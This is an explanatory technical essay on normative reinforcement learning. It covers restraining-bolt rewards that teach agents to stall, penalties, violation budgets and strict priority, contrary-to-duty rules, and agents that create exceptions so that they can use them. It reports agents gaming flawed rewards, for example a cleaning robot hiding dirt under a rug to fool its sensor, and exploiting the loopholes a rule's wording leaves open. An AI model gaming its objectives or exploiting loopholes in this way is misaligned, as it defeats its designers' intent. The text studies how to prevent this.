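Vacuous satisfaction does little harm when a program checks the trace once, after the run. But if the designer rewards compliance at every step, the agent gets reward even at steps where the rule doesn't apply. The restraining bolt rewards agents this way, and with a conditional rule it can teach an agent to stall.

### How the restraining bolt pays

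De Giacomo and colleagues took the name from the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. Their bolt attaches a reward r to each LTLf rule and tracks the rule with an automaton whose state the agent can see. After every move it adds up the payment:

reward for the step = the agent's ordinary reward + r for every rule whose automaton is now in an accepting state

According to the paper, the bolt can set r using only the order of magnitude of the agent's ordinary rewards. The experiments were consistent with this. In the video game Breakout, agents learned to clear the bricks column by column from left to right. The party robot learned to serve two guests one drink and one snack each after about a minute of simulated training.

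Those rules all describe a task to finish, so their automata accept only when the task is done. The training program ended the run at that point, so the agent gained nothing by delaying. A conditional rule such as "whenever you are at a tree, don't cut wood" is never completed. Its automaton accepts from the first step until the agent breaks the rule. Ending the run at the first acceptance would end it immediately, so the run has to continue, and the bolt gives the agent reward r at every step.

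Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, prove that an agent rewarded for obeying a conditional rule collects the reward at every step if the rule's trigger never occurs. In their experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more of these rewards and got stuck in cycles, though the paper doesn't report how often. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of the group's work, gives the example of a car that must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing. If the car earns a reward whenever this rule is satisfied, it earns one wherever there are no pedestrians, so it may learn to delay reaching its destination.

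### The merchant who stays with the bandits

Neufeld and colleagues give an example in which no choice of r helps. A merchant crosses a small map with a rock, a tree and a market. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. It starts in an area where bandits attack. If it fights, it gets away at once. It can also try to escape, but this always fails in this environment, and after 15 failed attempts it loses 50 points and the run ends.

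The rule is G(at_tree → ¬extract), which forbids cutting wood, and the bolt pays r for each step of compliance. The paper compares three policies:

- **Obey and trade.** The merchant fights its way out, takes ore from the rock after two steps, leaves the tree alone and sells the ore after ten.
- **Ignore the rule.** It does the same but also cuts wood at step four, which forfeits that step's r, and sells both resources.
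- **Stay in danger.** It tries to escape until the run ends. It never reaches the tree, so it complies throughout.

With discount factor γ, their values from the starting cell are:

V(obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

V(ignore) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

V(stay) = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

The designer wants the first value to be the largest. For obeying to beat ignoring the rule, V(obey) − V(ignore) must be positive:

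rγ⁴ − 50γ⁴ − 100γ¹⁰ > 0, so r > 50 + 100γ⁶

The right-hand side is the wood's value at the moment of cutting, when it earns 50 points immediately and 100 more six steps later. With γ = 0.9, r must be above 103.14.

For obeying to beat staying, V(obey) − V(stay) must be positive too. The first ten payments cancel, which leaves the five extra ones that the idle merchant collects:

50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ − r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) > 0

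With γ = 0.9, this becomes 85.66 − 1.428r > 0, so r must be below 59.99. But r must also be above 103.14, so no value of r meets both conditions.

The values for a few choices of r show what the merchant would learn instead:

| r | Obey and trade | Ignore the rule | Stay in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.4 | **143.0** | −10.3 |
| 50 | 401.0 | **435.9** | 386.8 |
| 80 | 596.4 | 611.6 | **625.0** |
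| 110 | 791.8 | 787.3 | **863.2** |

The best of the three policies is to cut the wood when r is at most about 73.6, and to stay with the bandits when r is higher. A designer who noticed the felled tree and raised r past that value would get an agent that stays with the bandits, which is also a failure.

### When one more step of waiting pays

The lower limit of 103.14 depends on the generous assumption that the merchant loses only one payment by cutting wood. In the ordinary automaton for an "always" rule, a breach is permanent, so the merchant would also lose the payments for steps four to nine. The lower limit then falls to 22.0, and obeying is the best of the three policies for any r between 22.0 and 59.99.

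That doesn't rescue the bolt, because the merchant has more than three options. Suppose it makes one failed escape attempt and then obeys and trades as before. All its earnings from trade arrive one step later, so they lose a tenth of their value, and the longer run brings one extra payment at the end. In general, if a compliant plan takes n steps and its task rewards are worth V at the start, waiting one step pays whenever

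rγⁿ > (1 − γ)V

For the merchant, V is 75.37 and n is 10, so the agent gains by waiting once r exceeds 21.6. For the agent to obey promptly, r would have to be above 22.0 and below 21.6. No value of r can do both, though one could if the prices were slightly different. The merchant example therefore proves that some tasks have no good compliance reward, which is all AIhub claims.

The inequality also shows that the discount factor, γ, strongly affects whether the merchant gains by waiting. De Giacomo and colleagues used γ = 0.999 in their experiments. At that value, the merchant would gain by waiting whenever r is above about 0.15, and without discounting it would gain whenever r is positive. A lower γ makes waiting less attractive. At 0.8, under the paper's assumption about breaches, an r between 76.2 and 79.6 makes prompt obedience better than cutting the wood, staying put or waiting one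 step. But Neufeld and colleagues object that designers may already have tuned γ to the main task. At 0.8 a sale ten steps away counts for only 11% of its price, compared with 35% at 0.9, so lowering γ could make the merchant trade worse in other ways.

### Charging for violations instead

Neufeld and colleagues propose a fix, the normative restraining bolt, which gives no reward for compliance and subtracts r for a violation. It replaces each rule with its negation, a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the rule. For the ban on cutting wood, the formula is F(at_tree ∧ extract), or "eventually, be at a tree and extract". The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as a statement that failure to fulfil it brings a sanction.

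With γ = 0.9, the three policies are now worth:

V(obey) = 75.37

V(ignore) = 143.04 − 0.656r

V(stay) = −10.29

Obeying the rule still beats ignoring it only if r is above 103.14. But obeying now beats staying in danger whatever the value of r, because neither policy breaks the rule and the payments that favoured staying are gone. Waiting one step now reduces the merchant's earnings by a tenth and brings in nothing. Since r no longer has an upper limit, a designer who finds the penalty too weak can raise it without making idleness more attractive.

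The bolt also has to handle exceptions, and it does use a positive reward for those. If the merchant is allowed to cut wood when it has none, the bolt gives a reward of 100 for doing so, which cancels the penalty of 100 for cutting. The merchant gets the reward and the penalty at the same time, so it can't collect the reward by waiting.

In the merchant example, the old and new bolts differ by exactly r at every step. If all runs had the same length, this difference would lower every policy's value by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The difference matters here because the merchant can choose between a run with ten compliance rewards and one with fifteen. Rewarding compliance is therefore much safer in a task with a fixed number of steps, as long as the rewards continue after the agent has finished its work.

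### Where the fault lies

The ban on cutting wood worked, because a merchant who spends the whole run with the bandits leaves the tree standing. The behaviour therefore does not meet the defeat condition for the ban alone, and is not a loophole in that rule. It does defeat the purpose of the bolt, which was to restrain an agent while it pursued its own goal, so the loophole is in the combination of the rule and its reward.

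The designer could keep the rule but reward compliance only once, when the run ends. De Giacomo and colleagues allow for this with a special symbol, "Done", which becomes true at the end of a run. If the merchant received r along with the proceeds of its sale, obeying would be better than cutting the wood for any r above 194.1, and staying in danger would never be the better choice. But the reward would come late, and agents on Bacchiani's coloured grids learned nothing from such a reward. A large final reward can also lead an agent to end the run early, with the task unfinished.

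If the designer kept the per-step reward but rewrote the rule to count only when it applies, the merchant would earn r for each step at a tree without cutting wood. An agent that could stay at the tree would then idle there for as long as possible. The loophole comes mostly from the per-step reward, because changing the reward closes it while rewriting the rule only moves it. The rule contributes because an idle agent complies with it, but anyone would want that from a ban on cutting wood.

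### What penalties leave open

An agent may still put off its task when delay earns no reward. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) put the merchant on a larger map where every route to the market passes through a dangerous area, and penalised it for entering one. The merchant circled near its home until the run timed out, so the ban again kept it out of danger but prevented the trade. Circling earned no reward, but it left the merchant better off than taking the penalty.

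The researchers solved this by adding a second rule, that the merchant must reach the market before sunset, and ranking it above the ban. The merchant then crossed one dangerous area because it had to, but avoided another even though the route through it offered more resources. In a different experiment on the same map, the researchers prevented the circling by forcing the merchant to keep moving toward the market.

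The paper also proves that, when the rules don't conflict, a policy that is optimal for every penalty minimises the discounted count of violations. Because of the discounting, an agent that can't avoid a violation still gains by putting it off. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps away counts about a third as much as one committed now.

The sunset rule worked partly because the merchant can't stop the sun from setting, but agents can control some other deadlines. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained neural networks to play Pac-Man under penalties. One rule required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and a second, less important rule prohibited eating ghosts at all. A player can satisfy both rules by eating no ghosts and never reaching 100 points.

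Agents trained with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, broke the first rule in about 41% of games and ate only 0.09 ghosts per game. So in at least half of their games they neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline, which means their score never reached 100. They won 18% of games, compared with 84% for DQN agents without any rules. These figures don't show whether Pac-Man was hanging back or the ghosts were catching it early. The paper attributes the poor result to DQN's difficulty with conflicting rules. Agents trained with PPO, another algorithm, did what the designers wanted under the same two rules. They ate about one ghost per game, missed the deadline in under 4% of games and won 82%.

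With the ban on eating ghosts as the only rule, penalties worked well for both algorithms:

| Training | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no rule | 3.71 | 84% |
| DQN, ban on eating ghosts | 0.009 | 93% |
| PPO, no rule | 3.64 | 85% |
| PPO, ban on eating ghosts | 0.005 | 89% |

Pac-Man wins only by clearing the maze, so these agents were not stalling. A restraining bolt that rewarded compliance would have given them a reward for every step in which they did not eat a ghost, including any they spent standing still.

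### Methods that still pay for compliance

Some later methods have kept the older design. One, published by Xiao, Li and Wang in 2024, trains a neural-network agent on a single temporal-logic formula and rewards compliance with it. In their Pac-Man paper, Neufeld and colleagues consider this method subject to the same "procrastination", but they infer this from how it gives rewards and did not test it. The inference is reasonable for conditional rules if the method gives rewards at every step and the agent can lengthen its run.

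*Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021) combines the two designs, with one reward for satisfying the formula and another for violations. The second doesn't cancel the first, so an agent might still gain reward by idling. But the method uses automata meant for endless runs, which have no end for an agent to postpone.

Neufeld also developed a design that avoids the problem without a bolt. In the separate table of expected violations that Alcaraz describes, an action that leads to no violations scores 0 and one that leads to n violations scores −n. Zero is the best possible score however long the run lasts, so an agent can't raise its score by waiting.

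## Penalties, violation budgets and absolute priority

Counting violations against the agent removes the reward for stalling, but the designer still has to decide how much weight to give the rule. The designer can penalize each violation, limit the average number of violations, or give the rule absolute priority over the reward. The same rule can produce very different policies depending on which option the designer chooses.

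Suppose a courier robot earns a total undiscounted reward of 6 per run if it takes the road around a park to reach its customer, and 10 if it takes a shortcut through the park. The rule is "never enter the park".

### A penalty works like a price

If the designer subtracts a penalty r for entering the park, the shortcut is worth 10 − r and the road is still worth 6. The robot takes the road only if r is more than 4. With a penalty of 3, it takes the shortcut in every run and receives 7.

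This is not a loophole, because the robot breaks the rule openly and so fails the compliance condition. A monitor would record a violation in every run, but a designer who looked only at the robot's reward would see an improvement.

A penalty that works at first can fail when the gain from breaking the rule grows. Suppose a penalty of 5 keeps the robot on the road. If customers start paying extra for speed and the shortcut becomes worth 20, the robot takes it and still ends up with 15 after the penalty. The gain can also grow without any change in the reward, because training makes the robot better at using the shortcut. Early on, the robot may keep getting stuck on tree roots, so that the shortcut is worth only 7 and a penalty of 2 is enough. Once it has learned to steer around the roots, the same penalty no longer works. A penalty tuned on a weak agent may therefore fail on a stronger one.

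In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues replaced this tuning with a calculation, in a method they call ordered normative restraining bolts. The designer ranks the rules, and a program finds the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking:

1. It lists every policy that would be best under some combination of penalties.
2. From this list it picks the policy that does best on the top-ranked rule. It uses the lower rules, in order, to break ties, and the agent's own task comes last.
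3. It solves a linear program, a standard kind of minimisation problem, for the smallest penalties that make this policy beat every other by a small margin.

The courier has only two policies worth listing, so the condition in the last step is 6 ≥ 10 − r + margin. With a margin of 0.1, the smallest sufficient penalty is r = 4.1. The paper proves that any policy that is optimal under the calculated penalties respects the ranking. That guarantee holds for the rewards used in the calculation, and the smallest sufficient penalty leaves little slack. If the shortcut becomes worth more than 10.1, a penalty of 4.1 no longer stops the robot from taking it.

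The calculated penalties don't always follow the rules' order of importance. On the merchant's larger map, the top-ranked rule, to reach the market before sunset, needs a penalty of only 15.5, while the lower-ranked ban on dangerous areas needs 57.5. This is probably because the merchant already earns money by reaching the market, whereas the dangerous route offers extra resources. The penalty therefore depends on how much the merchant would gain by breaking the rule as well as on how important the rule is.

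For two rules on that small map, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. Neufeld and colleagues found this calculation infeasible in their Pac-Man experiments, so they searched for penalties instead. For each set of rules, they tried 100 choices of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and trained five agents on each choice. As the penalty for eating ghosts rose, violations and scores both fell and then levelled off. The search settled on a penalty of 1,637. A ghost is worth only 200 points, so the gain from eating one could grow considerably before it exceeded the penalty.

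The resulting agents ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game despite the ban. Agents from two rival methods, which use a logical model of the game to plan with the ban in mind, ate 0.06 and 0.19 and scored slightly lower. When the rules allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, agents from the different methods broke the rules about equally often.

### A budget for violations

The designer can limit how often the agent breaks the rule instead of penalising each violation. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a budget to an ordinary decision process. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as maximising expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below the budget. They call the constraint soft if the budget is above zero and hard if it is zero.

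Let each run through the park cost 1, and set the budget at 0.1. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its average reward is

6(1 − p) + 10p = 6 + 4p

This rises with p, so the best policy uses the whole budget. The robot takes the shortcut in one run out of ten and earns 6.4 on average. It has to choose at random, because a robot that made the same choice in every run could not use a budget of 0.1 and would earn 6.

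Training under a budget often uses a penalty too, but the penalty changes during training. In the method Anwar and colleagues use, the training program raises the penalty while the cost is above the budget and lowers it while the cost is below. For the courier, the penalty settles at 4, where the road and the shortcut are equally good. If the shortcut becomes worth 20, further training raises the penalty to 14. The robot still enters the park in 10% of runs, though it now earns 7.4. So as the gain from breaking the rule grows, a budget limits violations much better than a fixed penalty does, as long as training continues.

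The agent also chooses on which runs to use its violation budget. Suppose one delivery in ten is an express order, for which the shortcut is worth 20, and the robot can tell which orders are express. Its best policy is to take the shortcut on every express order and no others. Violations then occur on the most urgent deliveries, where they may also be most dangerous.

Anwar and colleagues' definition discounts costs as well as rewards, so the same budget allows more violations if they happen later. With γ = 0.9, a budget of 0.1 allows a violation at step ten in about 29% of runs.

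### When spending the budget defeats the rule

Whether the 6.4 policy defeats the intent depends on why the designer chose 0.1. If the rule exists to protect the grass, and the grass recovers from one crossing in ten, the robot has done what the designer wanted. But if the rule exists because children play in the park, every crossing puts someone at risk, and a low average does not protect a child who is there when the robot crosses.

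In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) maximise reward only among policies that satisfy a logical constraint, which can include a probability such as "with probability at least 0.5". They explain that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of a system's parts and a broader argument about what is acceptable. Only some rules can be broken a certain share of the time. In their example of a home-care robot, breakfast should follow the shower on most days, but medication should follow breakfast every day except on fasting days.

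A threshold based on failure rates is the most open to abuse. Suppose the courier's designer set the limit at 0.1 because the robot sometimes skids off the road into the park. The designer meant to forgive accidents, but a limit on the average does not distinguish a skid from a deliberate shortcut. If the robot skids into the park in 4% of runs, the optimal policy takes deliberate shortcuts in most of the remaining 6% that the limit allows. Better tyres would then not reduce the number of runs that enter the park, because the robot would replace each avoided skid with a deliberate shortcut.

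This is a loophole because the robot complies with the written rule, which is now "enter the park in at most 10% of runs", while its deliberate crossings defeat the purpose of the allowance and earn more reward than staying on the road. If the labelling function can tell deliberate entries from skids, the designer could close the loophole by counting deliberate entries separately, with a budget of zero. If every way of leaving home carries some risk of a skid, setting the whole budget to zero would not work, because only a robot that stays at home could comply.

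### Absolute priority and the car in the garage

Under lexicographic priority, no gain in a lower-priority reward can justify a loss in a higher-priority one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that maximise one reward first, then a second among the policies that are best for the first, and so on. The paper proves that its algorithms converge to policies that respect this order. If avoiding the park comes first, the courier takes the road whether the shortcut is worth 10 or 10 million.

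Absolute priority causes problems when the road is slightly risky. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of skidding into the park on its way, while staying at home has no risk and earns nothing. Under absolute priority, the robot stays at home because 0 expected violations is fewer than 0.001. The deliveries don't affect this choice, and neither does any lower-ranked rule, such as "deliver medicine before noon", which the robot now breaks in every run.

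Neufeld and colleagues make the same objection with a self-driving car whose top-ranked rule is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car ignores its passenger and stays in the garage. They consider this a common danger in environments with unavoidable risk, where even a slight increase in risk can make the agent abandon its lower-ranked goals. Learning could make the problem worse, because an agent only estimates its risks, and under a strict ranking a tiny error in an estimate can determine what it does.

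Finite penalties handle this case easily. With a penalty r, the road is worth 6 − 0.001r, the shortcut 10 − r and staying at home 0, so the road is best whenever r is between about 4 and 6,000. Absolute priority behaves like a penalty above 6,000, which makes staying at home the best option.

The table compares the three arrangements. It gives the robot's choice and its average earnings before any penalty.

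| Force of the rule | Shortcut worth 10 | Shortcut worth 20 | Shortcut worth 10, slight risk on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | road, 6 | shortcut, 20 | road, 6 |
| Budget of 0.1 | shortcut in 10% of runs, 6.4 | shortcut in 10% of runs, 7.4 | shortcut in about 10% of runs, 6.4 |
| Absolute priority | road, 6 | road, 6 | stays at home, 0 |

The robot stays at home because its designer made the mistake of ranking the rule about the park above everything else without allowing for unavoidable risk. The robot has not found a loophole in the rule, since nobody in the park is worse off when it stays at home.

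One remedy is a threshold below which the agent treats all risks as equal. If the courier ignores differences below 0.01, the road and staying at home tie on safety, so it goes out to deliver because that earns more reward. But a threshold has some of the same problems as a budget, because the agent can use up whatever risk the designer has agreed to ignore. Training can also be unreliable. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes the few earlier methods for lexicographic tasks as heuristics without guarantees, and notes that agents trained with them may not reach the goal.

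### Softening the ranking in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues kept the ranking in their Pac-Man experiments but made it less strict. They scored each trained policy by adding its normalised game score to its weighted compliance with each rule. Compliance runs from 0, for the most violations possible, to 1, for none. The weights are powers of a number b, so with two ranked rules, the top one gets b² and the lower one b. At b = 10, violating the top rule one percentage point more is acceptable if it reduces violations of the lower rule by more than ten points. As b grows, the scoring approaches absolute priority.

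In the courier example, with the medicine rule ranked second, this scoring favours going out to deliver for any b up to about 1,000. It brings back an exchange rate between rules, but the designer chooses that rate directly and can see its effects in sample runs.

The researchers tested the effect of b with two rules that Pac-Man could satisfy together. The more important rule required it to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and the other allowed it to eat only the blue ghost. Raising b made Pac-Man slightly better at meeting the deadline but much worse at avoiding the orange ghost. The game score also rose, because orange ghosts are worth points too. A designer who insisted on strict priority here would have given up compliance with the lower rule for almost no improvement on the higher one.

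The search for penalties was imperfect. An alternative set for the same two rules cut missed deadlines among DQN agents from 17% of games to 8%, and forbidden ghosts from 0.21 to 0.05 per game. The search also required a lot of computation. Training one agent for 20 million steps took around five hours on one processor core, so 100 trials with five agents each would take about 2,500 core-hours.

When rules conflict, a good policy should break the lower-priority rule only as often as the higher-priority one requires. Given both the deadline and a complete ban on eating ghosts, PPO agents ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. In 1.6% of games, they ate a ghost but still missed the deadline. DQN agents trained on images of the game learned the simple ban almost perfectly, with 0.0009 violations per game, but could not learn the conflicting rules. The researchers blame the delay between failing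 to eat a ghost and the penalty for it.

### What a rule requires after the first violation

The courier's rule in LTLf is G ¬park, "always not in the park". Once the robot enters the park, the formula is false for that run, whatever happens next. If a cyclist bumps the robot onto the grass, leaving at once and driving around all afternoon violate the rule equally, so the rule gives the robot no reason to leave.

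Penalties have the same problem. In the normative restraining bolt, a violation leaves the automaton permanently in the state that triggers the penalty, so the agent is penalized at every remaining step, whether or not it breaks the rule again. Neufeld and colleagues (2024) report that a merchant in this position would have entered a second dangerous area after being forced through the first, because it faced punishment either way.

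The solution is to reset the automaton after each violation. For a ban on an action, or a duty to do something by a deadline, the automaton returns to its starting state. For a duty to keep something true until a deadline, it returns to the state just before the violation, so the duty stays in force. Each new violation then adds a penalty, and the penalties stop when the agent stops breaking the rule. With resetting, the merchant avoided the second dangerous area even though it offered more resources.

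Resetting makes the original rule apply again, but people often want someone who has broken a rule to do something different. A contrary-to-duty obligation is a rule that takes effect when another rule has been violated. In AIhub's driving example, cars should keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind, but if the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more space in front.

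Combining such rules in one formula doesn't work. Suppose the courier must never enter the park but, if it does, must drive at walking pace:

G ¬park ∧ G(park → slow)

The speed clause never changes the result, because a run that stays out of the park satisfies it vacuously and a run that enters the park fails the whole formula.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no formula of linear temporal logic can represent an obligation itself. If a formula meant "p is obligatory" and was true of exactly the runs that comply, its negation would mean "p is not obligatory". No run can violate that statement, so every run would satisfy the negation. A run that complied with the obligation would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible. A formula can describe the runs that comply, but it cannot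 rank the runs that don't.

Separate penalties can make a delivery agent take the road when it is open and, when roadworks close it, cut through the park at walking pace. Suppose the road earns a reward of 6, and the shortcut earns 10 at full speed and 8 at walking pace. If the designer subtracts 3 for entering the park and another 3 for speeding there, the fast shortcut drops to 4 and the slow one to 5.

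The penalty for entering the park still has to be large enough by itself to deter entry. If the designer set the penalties at 1 for entering and 10 for speeding, the robot would cross at walking pace in every run for a net reward of 7, following the contrary-to-duty rule but violating the ban.

The 2024 experiment used a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to surrender the goods when bandits attacked there. The merchant surrendered its goods in the dangerous area it had to cross and went around the next one. The 2025 calculation showed that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 would have been enough. The penalty for entering can probably be so low because a merchant that must surrender its goods gains little from a dangerous route.

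In Pac-Man, the contrary-to-duty rule was to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. When this rule was combined with the deadline and the complete ban on eating ghosts, PPO agents broke it about 0.003 times per game and DQN agents never did. With the extra rule, DQN agents also missed the deadline in 12% of games instead of 41%, and won 77% instead of 18%. The extra rule may not have caused these improvements, because the researchers searched for penalties separately for each set of rules.

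### Constraints that cured gaming

Designers can also add a constraint to stop an agent from exploiting a flawed reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* tests this with a robot on a five-by-five floor that has four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover a patch with a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty, while the true objective counts deliveries to the bin.

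An agent trained on the sensor alone covered two patches of dirt and delivered nothing. The constrained agent received a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for ending the run with dirt it had not delivered. Each of these tricks gains one point from the sensor, so the penalty was larger than the gain.

| | Sensor only | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
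| Patches delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

The sensor score does not distinguish the two agents, but the constraint clearly stopped the covering. The paper also describes the constrained agent as having no undelivered dirt, but its own accounts list one patch that the agent picked up and never delivered. The paper attributes the missing deliveries to inefficient movement, though discounting may also have contributed. With the paper's γ of 0.95, a penalty of 2 imposed 14 steps later counts for slightly less than the one point the agent gains by picking up the dirt.

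In addition to the penalty, the agent had demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back toward that of the unconstrained agent. Penalties can remove the incentive to cheat without teaching the agent to do the job. The final test covers only one floor layout.

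In this environment, the sensor's total gain always equals deliveries plus the number of tricks. If software stopped each run after K tricks, deliveries could never fall more than K below the sensor's gain. This bound would hold in every run, unlike a budget on the average number of tricks. The study did not test such a limit, and it would not make the robot deliver anything, since a robot that does nothing also satisfies the bound.

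The designer knew which constraint to add because they had built the loophole into the environment. The penalty covers the only two ways to get a good sensor reading without cleaning, and the equation depends on there being no others. Someone with a real cleaning robot would first have to discover the loopholes.

Anwar and colleagues had earlier tried to learn the constraint from examples. In one of their environments, an agent should drive clockwise around a track and earns 3 each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. Without constraints, it steps back and forth on one such tile and earns more than an expert who drives around properly. Their method assumes that the expert passed up this extra reward because some constraint ruled it out:

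1. Train an agent on the reward under the current constraints.
2. Compare its moves with the expert's.
3. Adjust the constraints to exclude moves that the agent makes and the expert doesn't, while keeping them as few as possible.
4. Repeat.

The agent eventually matched the expert's performance. The designers still had to find someone who already followed the missing rule, though they did not have to write it down.

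Learned constraints can easily be too broad. An alternative method, based on imitating the expert, did as well on the track as the method of Anwar and colleagues. The researchers then applied constraints learned from a simulated four-legged robot to two different robots. With the alternative method's constraints, the new robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots trained without constraints, apparently because the constraints ruled out too many harmless moves. With constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method, both robots matched the expert. However, that method's constraints depend only on the current state and action. It could learn "don't drive anticlockwise here", but it could learn "don't enter the office until you have been on the mat" only if the state included a record of whether the robot had been there.

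## Bringing about an exception in order to use it

Many rules have exceptions. A self-driving car should normally keep off the pavement, for example, but it may have to drive onto it to let a fire engine pass. Without exceptions, rules like this would sometimes do more harm than good. But if an agent can create the conditions for an exception, and earns more reward by doing what the rule normally prohibits, training may teach it to create those conditions on purpose.

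Alcaraz illustrates this with a version of Pac-Man that prohibits eating ghosts, except that Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Eating a ghost also earns points, so Pac-Man gains by walking up to orange ghosts and eating them. This doesn't break the rule, although the designer wanted Pac-Man to eat ghosts only as a last resort.

### Has anyone seen it happen?

Alcaraz attributes the example to Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, but that paper contains no self-defence exception. None of the eight sets of rules it tests lets Pac-Man eat a ghost because the ghost is close. The exception would also make little sense in that version of the game, where Pac-Man can eat only "scared" ghosts, which are no threat. The orange-ghost case is therefore an inference from the rewards, not something anyone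 observed in training.

The inference is reasonable, because an exception can remove a rule's whole effect on behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) trained Pac-Man in a small maze with one ghost. Pac-Man ate 0.851 ghosts per game without any rule, and 0.142 with a penalty for eating the ghost. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost, it again ate 0.851. The permission was always in force, so Pac-Man did not have to do anything to obtain it.

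Neufeld and colleagues did observe something closer to the orange-ghost case. They used a supervisor, a program that removes prohibited actions from Pac-Man's options before each move. Under a ban on eating ghosts, Pac-Man could break the rule only when it had no permitted action left, usually because it was trapped between two scared ghosts. They then tried two exceptions to the ban. Once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost, one exception let it eat any ghost for the rest of the game, and the other let it eat only ghosts of the same colour as the one it had eaten.

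| Rule (1,000 games each) | Violations | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|
| No ghosts | up to 43 | 43 |
| No ghosts, but any ghost after the first | 55 | 97 |
| No ghosts, but the same colour after the first | 57 | 68 |

Pac-Man clearly used the exceptions once it had them, eating 42 extra ghosts under the broader one and 11 under the narrower one. The paper also argues that the extra reward drew Pac-Man into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. That would mean it had learned to seek the exception, but the evidence is weak. Violations rose by only 12 or 14, and two counts of this size often differ by about 10 by chance. Besides, Pac-Man had to break the rule openly to get the exception, so the supervisor recorded a violation each time.

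Alcaraz also reports noticing the problem while testing a different architecture, and cites Neufeld's *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (2024) as another observation of it. But Neufeld's observation concerns avoidable deadlocks, which end in an open violation. In Neufeld's example, a car follows a one-way street to a private road, where it must either trespass or reverse illegally. The case for expecting agents to exploit exceptions is based mostly on the logic of maximising reward rather than on recorded examples.

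### From holiday cottages to learning agents

Alcaraz traces the problem to work in the 1990s on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and particularly to an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. In their example, the regulations for holiday cottages include three rules: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

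The clause about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so an owner who puts up a white fence inland still breaks the ban. The exception suspends the ban by the sea, so an owner there can put up a fence without breaking any rule.

An owner can't move a cottage to the sea to qualify for a fence. But if the regulations allowed a fence for anyone with a dog, an owner who wanted a fence could get a dog first, and the ban would no longer apply. Later work in deontic logic, much of it by Leendert van der Torre, therefore considered which facts an agent controls.

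Neufeld raised a similar issue for reinforcement learning in 2022. A parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital faces a conflict of duties they did not cause, and Neufeld saw no reason to punish them for speeding. If an agent's own actions cause the conflict, a penalty might be appropriate whatever it does next. Neufeld left how to tell these situations apart to later research.

### What counts as norm avoidance

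Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, took up that problem. They use "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent follows the formal rules but gets around their purpose without a direct violation. Alcaraz's thesis gives a more precise definition, which applies when an agent does what a rule prohibits while an exception suspends the rule. Two conditions describe acceptable reasons for doing this:

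1. **Outside cause.** Something other than the agent brought about the exception, and the agent has no way to reach its goal that complies with the rule.
2. **Legitimate purpose.** The exception came about on a fully compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant route would have left the rule in force.

As worded, the definition classifies behaviour as norm avoidance if it fails either condition. Alcaraz can't have intended this, because two behaviours that the thesis marks as correct would then count as norm avoidance. One is driving on the pavement when an obstacle blocks the only road. The car meets the first condition but not the second, because its only route to the goal does not comply with the rule. The definition works much better if meeting either condition is enough to excuse the agent.

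### Who is responsible for the exception?

To apply the definition, a program has to determine whether the agent brought about the exception. Alcaraz's method learns an extra table of Q-values for this, called Q_D. A step scores −1 if an exception suspends the rule and 0 if the rule is in force. The agent is responsible for the exception if it takes action a in state s when some other action x has a higher value:

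Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a)

When chance is involved, Q_D is roughly the negative of the exception's probability. The agent is therefore responsible if another action would have made the exception less likely. The program stores this for the rest of the run, because the agent may use the exception many steps later.

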